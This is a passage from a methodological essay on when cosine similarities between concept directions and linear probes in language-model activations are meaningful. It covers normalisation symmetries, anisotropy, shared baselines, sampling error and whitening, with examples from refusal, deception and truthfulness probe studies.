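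GPT-2 and other older models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of an activation's coordinates before rescaling them. This removes the activation's component along the all-ones vector (1, 1, ..., 1), so the assumption that the layer's output depends on every direction fails. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) identifies a symmetry group for these models, the rotations that leave the all-ones vector fixed. Stretching the all-ones component by any factor also leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, because no layer uses that component.

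A LayerNorm model's output is the same whether or not a displacement's mean is subtracted, so some raw cosines between displacements are arbitrary. For example, (3, 1, 2) and (3, 3, 0) have a raw cosine of 0.76, but subtracting their means of 2 leaves (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2), which are orthogonal. Subtracting each direction's mean before computing the cosine removes this arbitrariness. Ashkboos and colleagues do the equivalent for the whole model by building the subtraction into the embeddings and output weights, which reduces LayerNorm to RMSNorm.

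Some models also normalise each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. *Pangu Light* (2025) describes one such family, and Google's Gemma 3 models have the same design. The normalisation's gains are applied after the layer's last weight matrix, so no weights remain that could absorb a general rotation. If the gains are all different, only signed permutations and uniform scaling leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The model therefore has fewer equivalent versions, and the angles are at least as well defined as they would be without this normalisation.

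### Well defined is not the same as meaningful

The sceptical argument therefore fails in the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, because linear changes of coordinates that the architecture can absorb do not alter the raw cosine between two displacements or between two sets of probe weights. The cosine is a well-defined property of the model, and the Euclidean inner product plays a role in what the model computes.

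Suppose we add two displacements u and v to an activation h. The squared length ‖h + u + v‖² contains the term 2u'v, so their dot product affects the single number by which the normalization layer divides, but it has no other direct effect on that layer's computation. The gains and weights then stretch some directions far more than others, so two orthogonal displacements could have nearly the same effect on the output, and two nearly parallel ones quite different effects.

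Cosines based on the covariance of the activations, or on the model's output probabilities, are as well defined as Euclidean cosines. The architecture rules out arbitrary changes of coordinates, but we cannot infer from it which of these inner products reflects how concepts are related.

### One particular set of weights

At reading points where many coordinate systems are possible, one can still argue that angles are facts about the one set of weights that training produced. This argument has some support, because the function a model computes does not determine everything we might want to know about the model.

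Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, shows that two models with identical outputs can respond differently to further training. Multiplying a query matrix by c and dividing the key matrix by c leaves every prediction unchanged. But the Adam optimiser still takes steps of about the same size, which are too small for the enlarged matrix and too large for the shrunken one. Kim proves that no standard optimiser avoids this problem when both versions use the same learning rate. In a model with 124 million parameters, rescaling pairs of matrices partway through training barely affected the loss at first but raised the final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 3.78.

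Training also tends to produce only some of the equivalent versions of a model. A second paper, *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026), examined eight public models and found that equalising the sizes of paired matrices took scale factors between only 0.84 and 1.08. But it also notes that common compression methods deliberately apply function-preserving changes. Someone who downloads a compressed model may therefore get coordinates that training did not produce.

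The reply supports claims about one model. Yao and colleagues' requirement of stability across training runs applies to more general claims, such as that language models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. The requirement applies to the residual stream too, because a cosine can be well defined in each of two models and still be 0.1 in one and 0.6 in the other.

The evidence on stability across training runs is mixed. *Measured or Real?* (2026) compares three image classifiers that differ only in their random seeds. The same coordinate in two networks had an average correlation of 0.003 across images, which rose to 0.81 after the best rotation or reflection. Distances between pairs of images, which can be compared without alignment, had a correlation of 0.82. The comparison used the features just before the final linear layer, where nearly any invertible map would have left the predictions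 unchanged if the final layer were adjusted to compensate. Training therefore seems to constrain the geometry much more than the predictions require.

In *Context Staircase* (2026), by contrast, changing only the random seed produced visibly different cosines between token embeddings. Those models started training from unusually small weights, which may limit how far the result applies. Neither study measured concept directions in a large language model. A direct test would be to train the same model several times with different seeds and compute the cosine between, say, the refusal and harmfulness directions within each copy. This avoids having to align directions from different models.

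## What raises or lowers a raw cosine

The raw cosine is well defined in the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, but it can be high or low for reasons unrelated to the two concepts. It also depends on the distribution of the activations, the prompts, the number of examples and the estimation method.

### A common mean

Language-model activations tend to cluster around a point well away from zero. *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* (2026) recounts Ethayarajh's 2019 finding that the vectors BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 compute for words in context lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated sentences have high cosines with each other. Researchers call this uneven spread anisotropy.

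To see how a common mean inflates cosines, write each activation as m + e, where m is the mean of all activations and e averages zero. Two unrelated activations have an expected dot product of ‖m‖², and each has an expected squared length of ‖m‖² + s², where s² is the average of ‖e‖². Their cosine is therefore about

‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + s²).

If the mean activation makes up 99% of the activations' squared length, unrelated activations have a cosine of about 0.99. *Lost in State Space* (2026) cites that figure for BERT embeddings averaged over a text, and measures 0.9999 for the internal states of Mamba-130M, a non-transformer language model.

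Anisotropy persists in newer models, though its strength varies a lot. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) examines six recent large models and finds about 60 times as much anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B as in the next most anisotropic model. The usual remedy is to subtract the mean. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) finds that doing so in Pythia-160m lowers the average cosine between the centres of activation clusters from 0.362 to 0.002.

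A mean common to all activations does not affect a difference in means, because it cancels in the subtraction, as *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out for its steering vectors. It therefore cannot explain a high cosine between two such directions, though it could if each direction were simply the mean activation on examples of a concept, with nothing subtracted.

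### A few large coordinates

The other form of anisotropy does not cancel. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Timkey and van Schijndel that a handful of "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosines between embeddings. It links these dimensions to the "massive activations" of large language models, where single coordinates reach values in the thousands.

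Suppose two differences in means each have the value 10 in one such coordinate, and their remaining parts have length 5 and are orthogonal to each other. The dot product is 100 and each squared length is 125, so the cosine is 0.8, all of it from a single coordinate. If the two values had opposite signs, the cosine would be −0.8. A coordinate that is large but constant has no effect, because it cancels when the means are subtracted. Coordinates that vary widely cause the problem, because the two groups of prompts can easily differ there for an incidental reason, such as length or format.

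Timkey and van Schijndel's remedy was to standardise by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. This amounts to using a diagonal matrix M for the inner product. The result depends on the model's axes, so rotating the residual stream can change a standardised cosine even though it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Whitening avoids this by using the full covariance.

A dominant coordinate in the residual stream of an RMSNorm model is a real feature of the model, though it may have little to do with the concept. Steck and colleagues found that the sizes of the coordinates are arbitrary in some recommender models. *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* discusses implications of their result for deep embeddings generally, but the result does not carry over to the residual stream of an RMSNorm model.

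A simple check is to remove the direction of greatest variance and see how much of the concept direction remains. A forum post, *a necessity check for linear safety probes*, does this with the top principal component of the variation within each class. In Mistral at layer 14, the cosine between the difference in means before and after the removal was 0.12. The square of this cosine is the share of squared length that remains, so only about 1.4% was left and the other 98.6% lay along the single high-variance direction that was removed.

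In Gemma-2, the cosine between the original and reduced directions was 0.54. Projecting out the original direction raised the rate of the behaviour by 3 percentage points, whereas projecting out the reduced one lowered it by 17. But in Llama-3, removing the top component discarded useful signal for refusal and left the sycophancy direction unchanged (cosine 1.00). High-variance components can carry the concept, so discarding them by default is a mistake. Reporting the cosine both with and without the dominant component is more informative than reporting either alone.

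### The chance level

Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude 1/√d, which is the chance level. This is because a vector's squared cosines with d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each averages 1/d when the vector's direction is random. In Llama-3.3-70B's residual stream, where d = 8,192, the chance level is 0.011.

That baseline assumes that every direction is equally likely. A difference in means mostly lies where activations vary. Let λ₁, λ₂, ... be the variances along the principal axes of the data. For two independent random vectors with these variances, the mean squared dot product is the sum of the λᵢ², and the mean squared length is the sum of the λᵢ. The typical cosine is therefore about 1/√D, where

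D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + ...)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + ...).

D is one definition of effective dimension. It equals d if all the variances are equal. If the data vary equally in 100 dimensions and not at all in the rest, D is 100 and the chance level is 0.1, whatever the width of the model.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* estimates that its data, true and false statements of several kinds, has an effective dimension of less than 100 in a space of 8,192 dimensions. A cosine of 0.2 between two directions from such data is 18 times the chance level for 8,192 dimensions but only about twice the chance level for 100, so it is weak evidence that the concepts are related.

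For probe weights, low effective dimension can instead hide a relationship. If activations barely vary along a direction, the weight there barely affects the scores, and its fitted value may be mostly noise. Suppose two probes agree exactly on the dimensions that affect the scores, but half of each probe's squared length lies in thousands of other dimensions, where their weights are unrelated. Their raw cosine is 0.5, although they score the data almost identically. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* gives this as its reason for weighting the inner product by the covariance.

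Shuffling the labels gives a better baseline than drawing random vectors, because the difference in means between two random groups of the same activations varies along the same axes as the data. Repeating the shuffle gives a distribution of chance cosines. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* reports each cosine divided by the standard deviation of its baseline, which makes values from layers with different anisotropy easier to compare.

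A direction can carry information about a concept even when its cosine with the concept direction is at the chance level. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted directions that separate harmful from benign prompts in 12 small models. Random directions were on average 88 degrees from the fitted difference in means, a cosine of about 0.03. Yet a random direction separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.74, after its sign was chosen to give the higher AUROC.

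### Subtracting the same baseline

Researchers often build several directions by subtracting the same neutral prompts from different sets of concept prompts. This alone can produce a substantial cosine.

Let A, B and C be the mean activations on three unrelated sets of prompts, measured from the overall mean. Suppose that they are orthogonal and all have length s. If C is the neutral set, the two concept directions are A − C and B − C, and

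(A − C)'(B − C) = A'B − A'C − C'B + C'C = s²,

‖A − C‖² = ‖B − C‖² = 2s².

The cosine is s²/(2s²) = 0.5. Geometrically, three points at equal distances from each other form an equilateral triangle, so the angle at corner C is 60 degrees.

If the neutral mean has length c instead, the cosine becomes c²/(s² + c²). The cosine is 0.2 when the neutral mean is half as far from the overall mean as the concept means are, and 0.8 when it is twice as far. The artefact is therefore largest when the neutral set is narrow and unusual, and it almost disappears when the set is varied and its mean is close to the overall mean.

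The directions for the 11 refusal categories described earlier typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other. Unrelated categories would give similar values if their directions were all computed by subtracting the same benign prompts and the three-point picture held. A cosine of 0.5 is therefore no evidence of a common refusal mechanism until someone has ruled out the shared baseline as its cause, though the categories may still be related.

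The baseline can also introduce differences unrelated to any concept. Llorente-Saguer compared harmful prompts from the AdvBench dataset with benign ones from Alpaca and found that every AdvBench prompt ended in punctuation, compared with 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts. A classifier using only the final punctuation mark had an AUROC above 0.99. Any two directions built by subtracting Alpaca activations from activations on punctuated prompts could share a punctuation component. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation marks before extracting activations.

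*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) compares two directions in Gemma-2-9B-IT, one for harmful prompts and one for self-referential prompts, both of which the model refuses. It computes each direction by subtracting the same normal prompts, and gets a cosine of 0.252, or about 75 degrees. To check whether the shared baseline explains this result, it projects all three groups onto an axis that separates the two kinds of refusal. The harmful prompts average +81.2, the self-referential ones −78.4 and the normal ones +2.9. Because the normal prompts fall in the middle, the paper concludes that it has ruled out a "shared-anchor artifact".

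The check shows only that the two kinds of refusal differ, not how much of the 0.252 comes from the shared baseline. In the equilateral triangle, C also projects onto the midpoint between A and B, so unrelated groups would pass the check too. This doesn't undermine the paper's main claim that the directions are distinct, because a shared baseline of this kind would make them look more alike. The paper's ablations also support the claim, since removing each direction selectively reduced its own kind of refusal.

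Splitting the neutral prompts into two samples removes only the shared sampling error, because both sample means still approach the same C as the samples grow. Giving each concept its own matched controls works better. If A equals its control plus the effect of the concept, subtracting the control leaves only the effect, with no shared baseline.

Son and colleagues follow this approach for the cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 between knowledge-based and safety-based refusals. They use 213 matched sets of four prompts, with one refused prompt and one control for each type of refusal. They also check whether similar prompt templates explain the resemblance between the two refused types. At every layer, the two types of control prompt had more similar activations than the two types of refused prompt, so templates are an unlikely explanation. Any other difference from the controls that both refused types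 share would still raise the cosine.

Subtracting the average of all the groups under comparison replaces one artefact with another. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if the K centred vectors have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(K − 1). The centred vectors add up to zero, so in the squared length of their sum, the pairwise dot products must cancel the vectors' own squared lengths. The average is −0.1 with 11 groups and −0.5 with three, so the same triangle gives +0.5 when we measure from a corner and −0.5 when we measure from the centre. With two groups, the vectors are always exactly opposite. The paper withdraws evidence from its own earlier report because of this identity. Centring on the mean of a large, separate collection of prompts avoids the problem.

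### Sampling error

Limited data usually lowers a cosine. Let û = u + e and v̂ = v + f be estimates of the true directions u and v, where the errors e and f are independent and average zero. On average the errors leave the dot product unchanged, so û'v̂ is still about u'v. But they add to the lengths, because ‖û‖² is about ‖u‖² plus the average of ‖e‖². Define the reliability R of an estimate as the share of its expected squared length that is not error. Then

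observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(Rᵤ Rᵥ).

If the true cosine is 0.8 and each direction has a reliability of 0.5, the observed cosine is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A researcher might then conclude that two closely related directions are largely separate.

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) explains that the reliability of a difference in means depends on a single number, κ = nt². Here n is the number of examples per class, and t is the distance between the class means per coordinate, in units of the standard deviation within a class, σ. (In Varshney's notation, t is ρ/√d.) Each class mean has an error variance of σ²/n in every coordinate, so their difference has an error variance of 2σ²/n, and the reliability is 1/(1 + 2/κ). An estimate from half the data has twice the error variance, so two estimates from separate halves have an expected cosine of 1/(1 + 4/κ). The table applies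 these formulas to a weak contrast with t = 0.1.

| Examples per class | Cosine between half-sample estimates | Reliability of the full estimate | Observed cosine if the true one is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 5,000 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

The second column suggests how to correct for the noise. We split the examples for one concept at random into halves, estimate the direction from each, and compute the cosine between the two estimates. With 200 examples per class this is about 1/3. The full estimate uses twice as much data, and the Spearman–Brown formula, which *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses for a similar purpose, converts the half-sample value r into the reliability of the full estimate:

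R = 2r / (1 + r) = (2/3) / (4/3) = 0.5.

Doing the same for the other concept and dividing the observed 0.4 by √(0.5 × 0.5) recovers 0.8.

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives a variant that needs no conversion. For correlations, the variant divides the agreement between halves of different observers' data by the agreement between halves of the same observer's data. For directions, we compare the first half of one concept's data with the second half of the other's, which gives about 0.8/3 = 0.27 here, and divide by 1/3. This version also helps when both concepts use the same neutral prompts, because the errors stay independent if the halves share no prompts.

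How much noise matters depends on the contrast. Varshney measured t on harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at 0.84 to 1.56 across six layers, far above the 0.1 in the table. With 256 prompts per class, half-sample estimates had cosines of 0.979 to 0.994, and the formula predicted them to within 0.0008. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* needed only 32 harmful and 32 benign prompts for estimates of the same category's direction to have cosines of typically 0.95 or more. Noise therefore cannot explain why the directions for different categories have cosines of only 0.4 to 0.6. Subtler contrasts, such as sycophantic against sincere agreement, may have much smaller values of t, which researchers would have to measure.

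The split-half cosine, rather than 1, is the benchmark for claims that two directions are the same. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses this benchmark to judge the cosine between directions for missed cases and for false alarms. Varshney applies it to quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. An earlier paper had reported a cosine of 0.996 between a model's refusal direction before and after compression, without stating how many prompts it used for that figure. Varshney shows that two independent estimates in an unchanged model might agree no better than that.

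In Varshney's test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the cosine between the directions estimated before and after 4-bit compression was 0.9647. Estimates from two halves of the sample in the compressed model had a cosine of 0.9803, with a standard deviation of 0.0052, so compression had moved the direction by more than noise could explain. After 8-bit compression, the cosine with the original direction was 0.9999. This can exceed the half-sample value because the estimates before and after compression use the same prompts and share most of their errors.

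A random split catches only errors that differ between the halves. If all the data share a confound, it appears in both halves and counts as reliable signal. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of emotion directions in a speech model, therefore splits its data by speaker, so that no voice appears in both halves. About a third of the apparent similarity between different emotions came from shared voices. With the split by speaker, the angry direction had a cosine of 0.65 with the angry direction from other speakers, but also 0.60 with surprise. For sadness, the cosine between speaker groups was 0.58 higher than the cosine with the closest other emotion. These margins also separated the emotions that steering could produce from those it could not. For text, the equivalent would be to split by topic or prompt template.

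### The same concept from different estimators

Even with unlimited data, different estimators can converge on different directions. Bajwa and Poesio built five directions for each of three behaviours (deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two were differences in means and three were logistic-regression probes. They also varied how they combined the tokens of a text (the pooling). Some directions used only the last token, others weighted all tokens equally, and one used weights learned by a small attention mechanism. For each behaviour, they gave the directions the same orientation and computed the ten pairwise cosines at a single layer. They interpret a cosine near 1 as two estimators finding the same direction, and a cosine well below 1 as the estimators finding different directions.

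The directions also behaved differently. For deception, all five had AUROCs of at least 0.948 on held-out examples of the training type, but only 0.571 to 0.722 on new types of deception. At the strongest setting, steering with the difference in means shifted the model's judgement of whether a text was deceptive by 1.53 times the normal gap between honest and deceptive texts, compared with 0.13 times for logistic regression with the same pooling. For sycophancy, taking the difference in means at the last token instead of averaging over all tokens raised the AUROC on new data from 0.802 to 0.879. The replies followed a template and differed mainly in their final word, so averaging diluted the signal.

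Llorente-Saguer measured how far apart such choices can put two directions for harmful prompts.

| What is compared | Mean angle | Equivalent cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means and a probe optimised for AUROC, same pooling | 9° | 0.99 |
| Maximum over tokens and last token only, same layer | 73° | 0.30 |
| Difference in means and a direction fitted to score by angle | 73° | 0.29 |
| Difference in means and a random direction | 88° | 0.03 |

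Both directions in the second row come from chat-formatted harmful and benign prompts, and each still separated those prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.91 under the other's pooling. If one paper had called the first direction "harmfulness" and another had called the second "refusal", readers could have mistaken the angle for a separation between two concepts.

The optimisation that produced the 9-degree angle started from the difference in means and took at most 300 steps, so it may have stayed close to its starting point. Sadeghi and Becker's best probes were much further from the difference in means. Maximum pooling also makes the result depend on the choice of coordinates. It takes the highest value of each coordinate separately, possibly from different tokens, and rotating the residual stream changes which values are highest, even though rotation leaves ordinary cosines unchanged. Averaging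 over tokens, or taking the last one, avoids this dependence.

Directions learned by optimisation can also depend on the random seed, and different directions can steer a model to the same behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trains steering vectors that make a model treat a codename such as "City 12345" as London. Subtracting the codename's activations from London's gives a vector that also steers well in early layers. The learned vectors had very low cosines with these differences, and noticeably low cosines with one another when only the seed changed.

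A comparison between two concepts should use the same estimator, pooling and layer for both, and should then be repeated with another estimator. The cosine between two estimates of the same concept is a useful reference. If two methods produce deception directions with a cosine of only 0.4, then a cosine of 0.4 between one method's deception direction and the other's sycophancy direction is no evidence that the concepts differ.

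## Whitening and the covariance-weighted cosine

Uneven variance in the data can distort raw cosines because the Euclidean inner product gives every direction the same weight. Whitening corrects for this by measuring each direction in units of the data's spread along it.

### Whitening step by step

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of a set of activations. Whitening multiplies each activation x by a matrix W chosen so that the covariance of Wx is the identity matrix. The new coordinates each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. One way to whiten is to rotate the activations onto their principal axes, which removes the correlations, and then divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. Standardising skips the rotation, so it doesn't remove the correlations.

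Suppose the activations are two-dimensional, with uncorrelated coordinates whose variances are 100 and 1, so that Σ = diag(100, 1). Two concepts have the displacements (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their dot product is 100 − 1 = 99 and each squared length is 101, so the raw cosine is 99/101 ≈ 0.98, an angle of about 11 degrees. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, whitening only divides each one by its standard deviation, which is 10 for the first and 1 for the second. The displacements become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine is 0, an angle of 90 degrees.

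Relative to the spread of the data, each concept moves the activations equally far along both axes. The two concepts move them in the same direction along the first axis and in opposite directions along the second, so the two axes' contributions cancel and the whitened cosine is zero. The raw cosine gives less weight to the second axis because the components along the first are larger.

Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, show that W whitens the data whenever W'W = Σ⁻¹. Infinitely many matrices meet this condition, but any two of them differ only by a rotation or reflection, so they all give the same angles. For displacements u and v, the dot product after whitening is

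(Wu)'(Wv) = u'W'Wv = u'Σ⁻¹v.

Whitening displacements and taking the ordinary cosine is therefore the same as using the inner product with M = Σ⁻¹.

### Probe weights need the covariance itself

By the earlier rule for probe weights, whitening changes w to (W⁻¹)'w. For two probes w and z, the dot product after whitening is

w'W⁻¹(W⁻¹)'z = w'(W'W)⁻¹z = w'Σz.

So for probe weights, M is Σ and not its inverse. The resulting covariance-weighted cosine is

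w'Σz / √(w'Σw · z'Σz).

The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the data, and w'Σw and z'Σz are the scores' variances. The covariance-weighted cosine is therefore the Pearson correlation between the scores. It is 1 if one probe's scores are an increasing linear function of the other's, and 0 if the scores have no linear relationship.

In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) call the covariance-weighted cosine "Mahalanobis cosine similarity". The name can mislead because, as they point out, the older Mahalanobis distance between data points uses the inverse weighting, Σ⁻¹.

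Using the wrong matrix can greatly change the cosine. If (10, 1) and (10, −1) are probe weights, their covariance-weighted cosine in the example is 9,999/10,001, or 0.9998. The two probes' scores are almost identical because both depend mostly on the first coordinate, which has by far the larger variance. If the same arrays are displacements, their cosine is 0.

The two rules agree when the probes and displacements describe the same concepts in a matching way. Let d₁ and d₂ be two differences in means, and build a Fisher probe for each with one shared covariance matrix S, so that w₁ = S⁻¹d₁ and w₂ = S⁻¹d₂. Then

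w₁'Sw₂ = d₁'S⁻¹SS⁻¹d₂ = d₁'S⁻¹d₂.

The lengths match for the same reason, so the cosines are equal. With S = diag(100, 1), the example gives these values:

| | Arrays | Raw cosine | Cosine with the appropriate M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacements | (10, 1) and (10, −1) | 0.98 | 0 |
| Fisher probes | (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) | −0.98 | 0 |

Using raw cosines, one researcher would conclude that the two concepts are nearly identical and another that they are nearly opposite. The agreement in the last column depends on the shared S, but probes trained on different datasets usually have different covariance matrices, and logistic regression only approximates a Fisher probe.

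In the same example, the displacement (10, 1) and its Fisher probe (0.1, 1) have a raw cosine of only 0.20, although both represent the same concept. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proves that a difference in means is parallel to its Fisher probe only if the difference is an eigenvector of the within-class covariance, meaning that it lies along a principal axis or in the span of principal axes with equal variance. This helps explain the low cosines that Sadeghi and Becker found between probes and differences in means for the same concept.

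Brain-imaging researchers use the same conversion as Sadeghi and Becker to interpret classifiers, multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it because classifier weights can reflect correlations among the inputs rather than the sources of the signal, a point it credits to *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues.

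### The same angle in every coordinate system

Now multiply all the activations by an invertible matrix A, with or without adding a constant vector. The covariance becomes AΣA' and the displacements become Au and Av. Their new inner product is

(Au)'(AΣA')⁻¹(Av) = u'A'(A')⁻¹Σ⁻¹A⁻¹Av = u'Σ⁻¹v.

Probe weights w and z become (A⁻¹)'w and (A⁻¹)'z, and their new inner product is

w'A⁻¹(AΣA')(A⁻¹)'z = w'Σz.

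Both inner products are unchanged, so the lengths and cosines are too. These cosines are well defined even where the raw cosine is arbitrary, such as for value vectors or for activations read after a normalisation layer's gains are applied.

The covariance has to be taken around the mean. Cain describes whitening as a way to fix the inner product and defines Σ as the average of hh' over activations h, which is the covariance only if the mean activation is zero. If the mean is m, this average equals the covariance plus mm', so each probe's score on the mean activation affects the cosine, although it has no effect on AUROC. With a large enough common mean, two unrelated probes could have a cosine near 1 or −1.

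### The angle now depends on the data

Despite this invariance, the cosine still depends on the data used to estimate Σ. If the activations in the example had a covariance of diag(1, 1), the displacements would have a cosine of 0.98 again, and with diag(1, 100) it would be 0.9998. Every positive definite matrix is the covariance of some possible dataset, so in principle a researcher can still get any angle between independent directions. But a dataset is easier to defend than an arbitrary matrix, because readers can judge whether it suits the question.

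Correlations between concepts in the data matter as much as variances. Suppose one probe reads harmfulness from the first coordinate and another reads refusal from the second, so their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The covariance-weighted cosine between them is then the correlation between the two coordinates, which might be 0.9 in a dataset where the model refuses nearly all harmful prompts and few harmless ones. Adding enough harmful prompts that the model answers, and harmless ones that it refuses, could reduce the cosine to 0 without changing the model or the probes.

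The displacements (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of −0.9 on the first dataset because increasing either coordinate alone moves a point off the trend in the data, and the two displacements move it to opposite sides.

A high-variance direction can also carry information that two concepts share, and whitening the displacements reduces that direction's weight. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) studies the planes in which a model represents two timers. The most closely aligned direction between the planes had 5.1 times the variance of a random direction and accounted for about 47% of the above-chance accuracy in decoding one of the timers. Whitening by the within-class covariance before estimating the planes increased the angle between them to the range for unrelated subspaces. It also made decoding across timers worse, so it had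 suppressed something the two representations shared. Treating the whitened angle as the true one and the raw angle as an artefact would therefore be a mistake.

### Estimating the covariance

Whitening displacements is much harder than weighting probes when data is limited, because whitening needs the inverse of Σ. Directions with very little variance get very large weights in the inverse, and their variances are the hardest to estimate accurately. If there are fewer examples than coordinates, the sample covariance has no inverse.

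In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied why training on harmless reasoning data can make a model comply with more harmful requests. In two Qwen2.5 models, they compared a direction from incorrect to correct reasoning with a direction from compliance to refusal. Both directions are displacements, so they weighted the cosine by the inverse covariance. The cosine was negative in most layers, averaging about −0.13 in the layers they identified as most relevant to safety decisions and reaching −0.75 near the end of the larger model. They conclude that improving a model's reasoning tends to push its activations away from refusal.

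Zhu and colleagues estimated the covariance from 600 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Once the mean is subtracted, 600 activations span at most 599 dimensions, so at least 1,449 of the smaller model's 2,048 dimensions had a sample variance of exactly zero. To make the matrix invertible, they added 0.001 to the variance in every direction. In the inverse, the directions with no observed variance have a weight of 1,000, the highest possible. The cosine could therefore depend heavily on directions about which the 600 prompts provide no information.

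The added constant also breaks the invariance proved above, because a fixed multiple of the identity matrix does not change with the coordinates the way a covariance does. Zhu and colleagues measured the covariance at the end of prompts but computed the directions at the end of full conversations, so the covariance does not capture how activations vary across responses. The negative cosines may still be right, but repeating the calculation with other constants and with a covariance measured on responses would show how much they depend on these choices.

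Whitening may be inaccurate even with more examples than coordinates. In *Whitening Spherical Gaussian Mixtures in the Large-Dimensional Regime*, Boudjemaa, Kalle and colleagues (2025) calculated the error for a method that subtracts the estimated noise from the covariance and then whitens the few dimensions that separate clusters of data. If the covariance is known perfectly, the cluster means become orthogonal. As an example, two equally common clusters might have means of length 1 with a raw cosine of 0.5, and a noise variance of 0.1 in each coordinate. In large dimensions, their formula then gives a whitened cosine of about 0.04 with ten examples per dimension and 0.32 with one example per dimension. If the noise makes one of the two dimensions that separate the clusters undetectable but not the other, the whitened means become parallel.

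Boudjemaa and colleagues derive a correction for their model. For general use, *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) recommends shrinkage, which adjusts the estimated variances to make extreme weights less likely.

The covariance-weighted cosine between probes avoids most of this trouble because it uses Σ without inverting it, so poorly estimated low-variance directions have little influence. Ying and colleagues worked with up to 8,192 coordinates and at most about 4,000 examples per dataset, but replacing the sample covariance with a shrinkage estimate changed their R² values by at most 0.001.

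Training new probes on whitened activations is a different operation from comparing existing probes under Σ, because the penalty in logistic regression depends on the coordinates. Suppose a probe has weights v₁, v₂, ... on the whitened principal coordinates, whose original variances were λ₁, λ₂, ... The usual penalty on its squared length in the original coordinates is proportional to

v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + ...

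A direction with a variance of 1 incurs 100 times the penalty of one with a variance of 100 for the same effect on the scores. Holstege and colleagues show that this makes ordinary probes rely more on high-variance features, including misleading ones. In their simulation, one misleading high-variance feature matched the label in 90% of training examples. Probes trained on whitened data relied on it much less than those trained on the original data.

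### Predicting how well a probe transfers

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (February 2026) fitted straight lines relating the cosine between truthfulness probes to the probes' AUROC on other datasets. The covariance-weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), while the raw cosine explained 56%. In June, Ying and colleagues extended the test to three models, four layers of the largest model, and 24 datasets. Ten of the datasets concern truthfulness, six concern gender classification, and eight are general language tasks such as classifying sentiment or topic.

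For each pair of datasets within a group, they trained a logistic-regression probe on one and applied it to the other, the target. They split the target data in half. They used one half to estimate the covariance, train a reference probe, and compute the cosine between the two probes. They measured the first probe's AUROC on the other half.

| Model and datasets | R², covariance-weighted cosine | R², raw cosine | R², variances only |
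|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general tasks | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The Llama-3.3-70B rows are for layer 33. At layers 20, 50 and 65, the covariance-weighted cosine had an R² of 0.96 to 0.99 on the truthfulness datasets. The last column uses only the variance of each coordinate, not the correlations between coordinates. It is mostly no better than the raw cosine, so standardising the activations would not have solved the problem.

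R² measures how closely the results follow a straight line, so it understates how useful the raw cosine is for some purposes. In the February results, the raw cosine's squared rank correlation with AUROC was 0.75, against 0.95 for the covariance-weighted cosine. A researcher who only wanted to rank probes by how well they transfer could have learned a fair amount from the raw cosine.

When the covariance comes from the target data, the angle can also reflect transfer that works better in one direction than the other, as Son and colleagues found between two types of refusal. The cosine between probes A and B can be high under the covariance of B's data but low under that of A's data.

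### Why the relationship is almost a straight line

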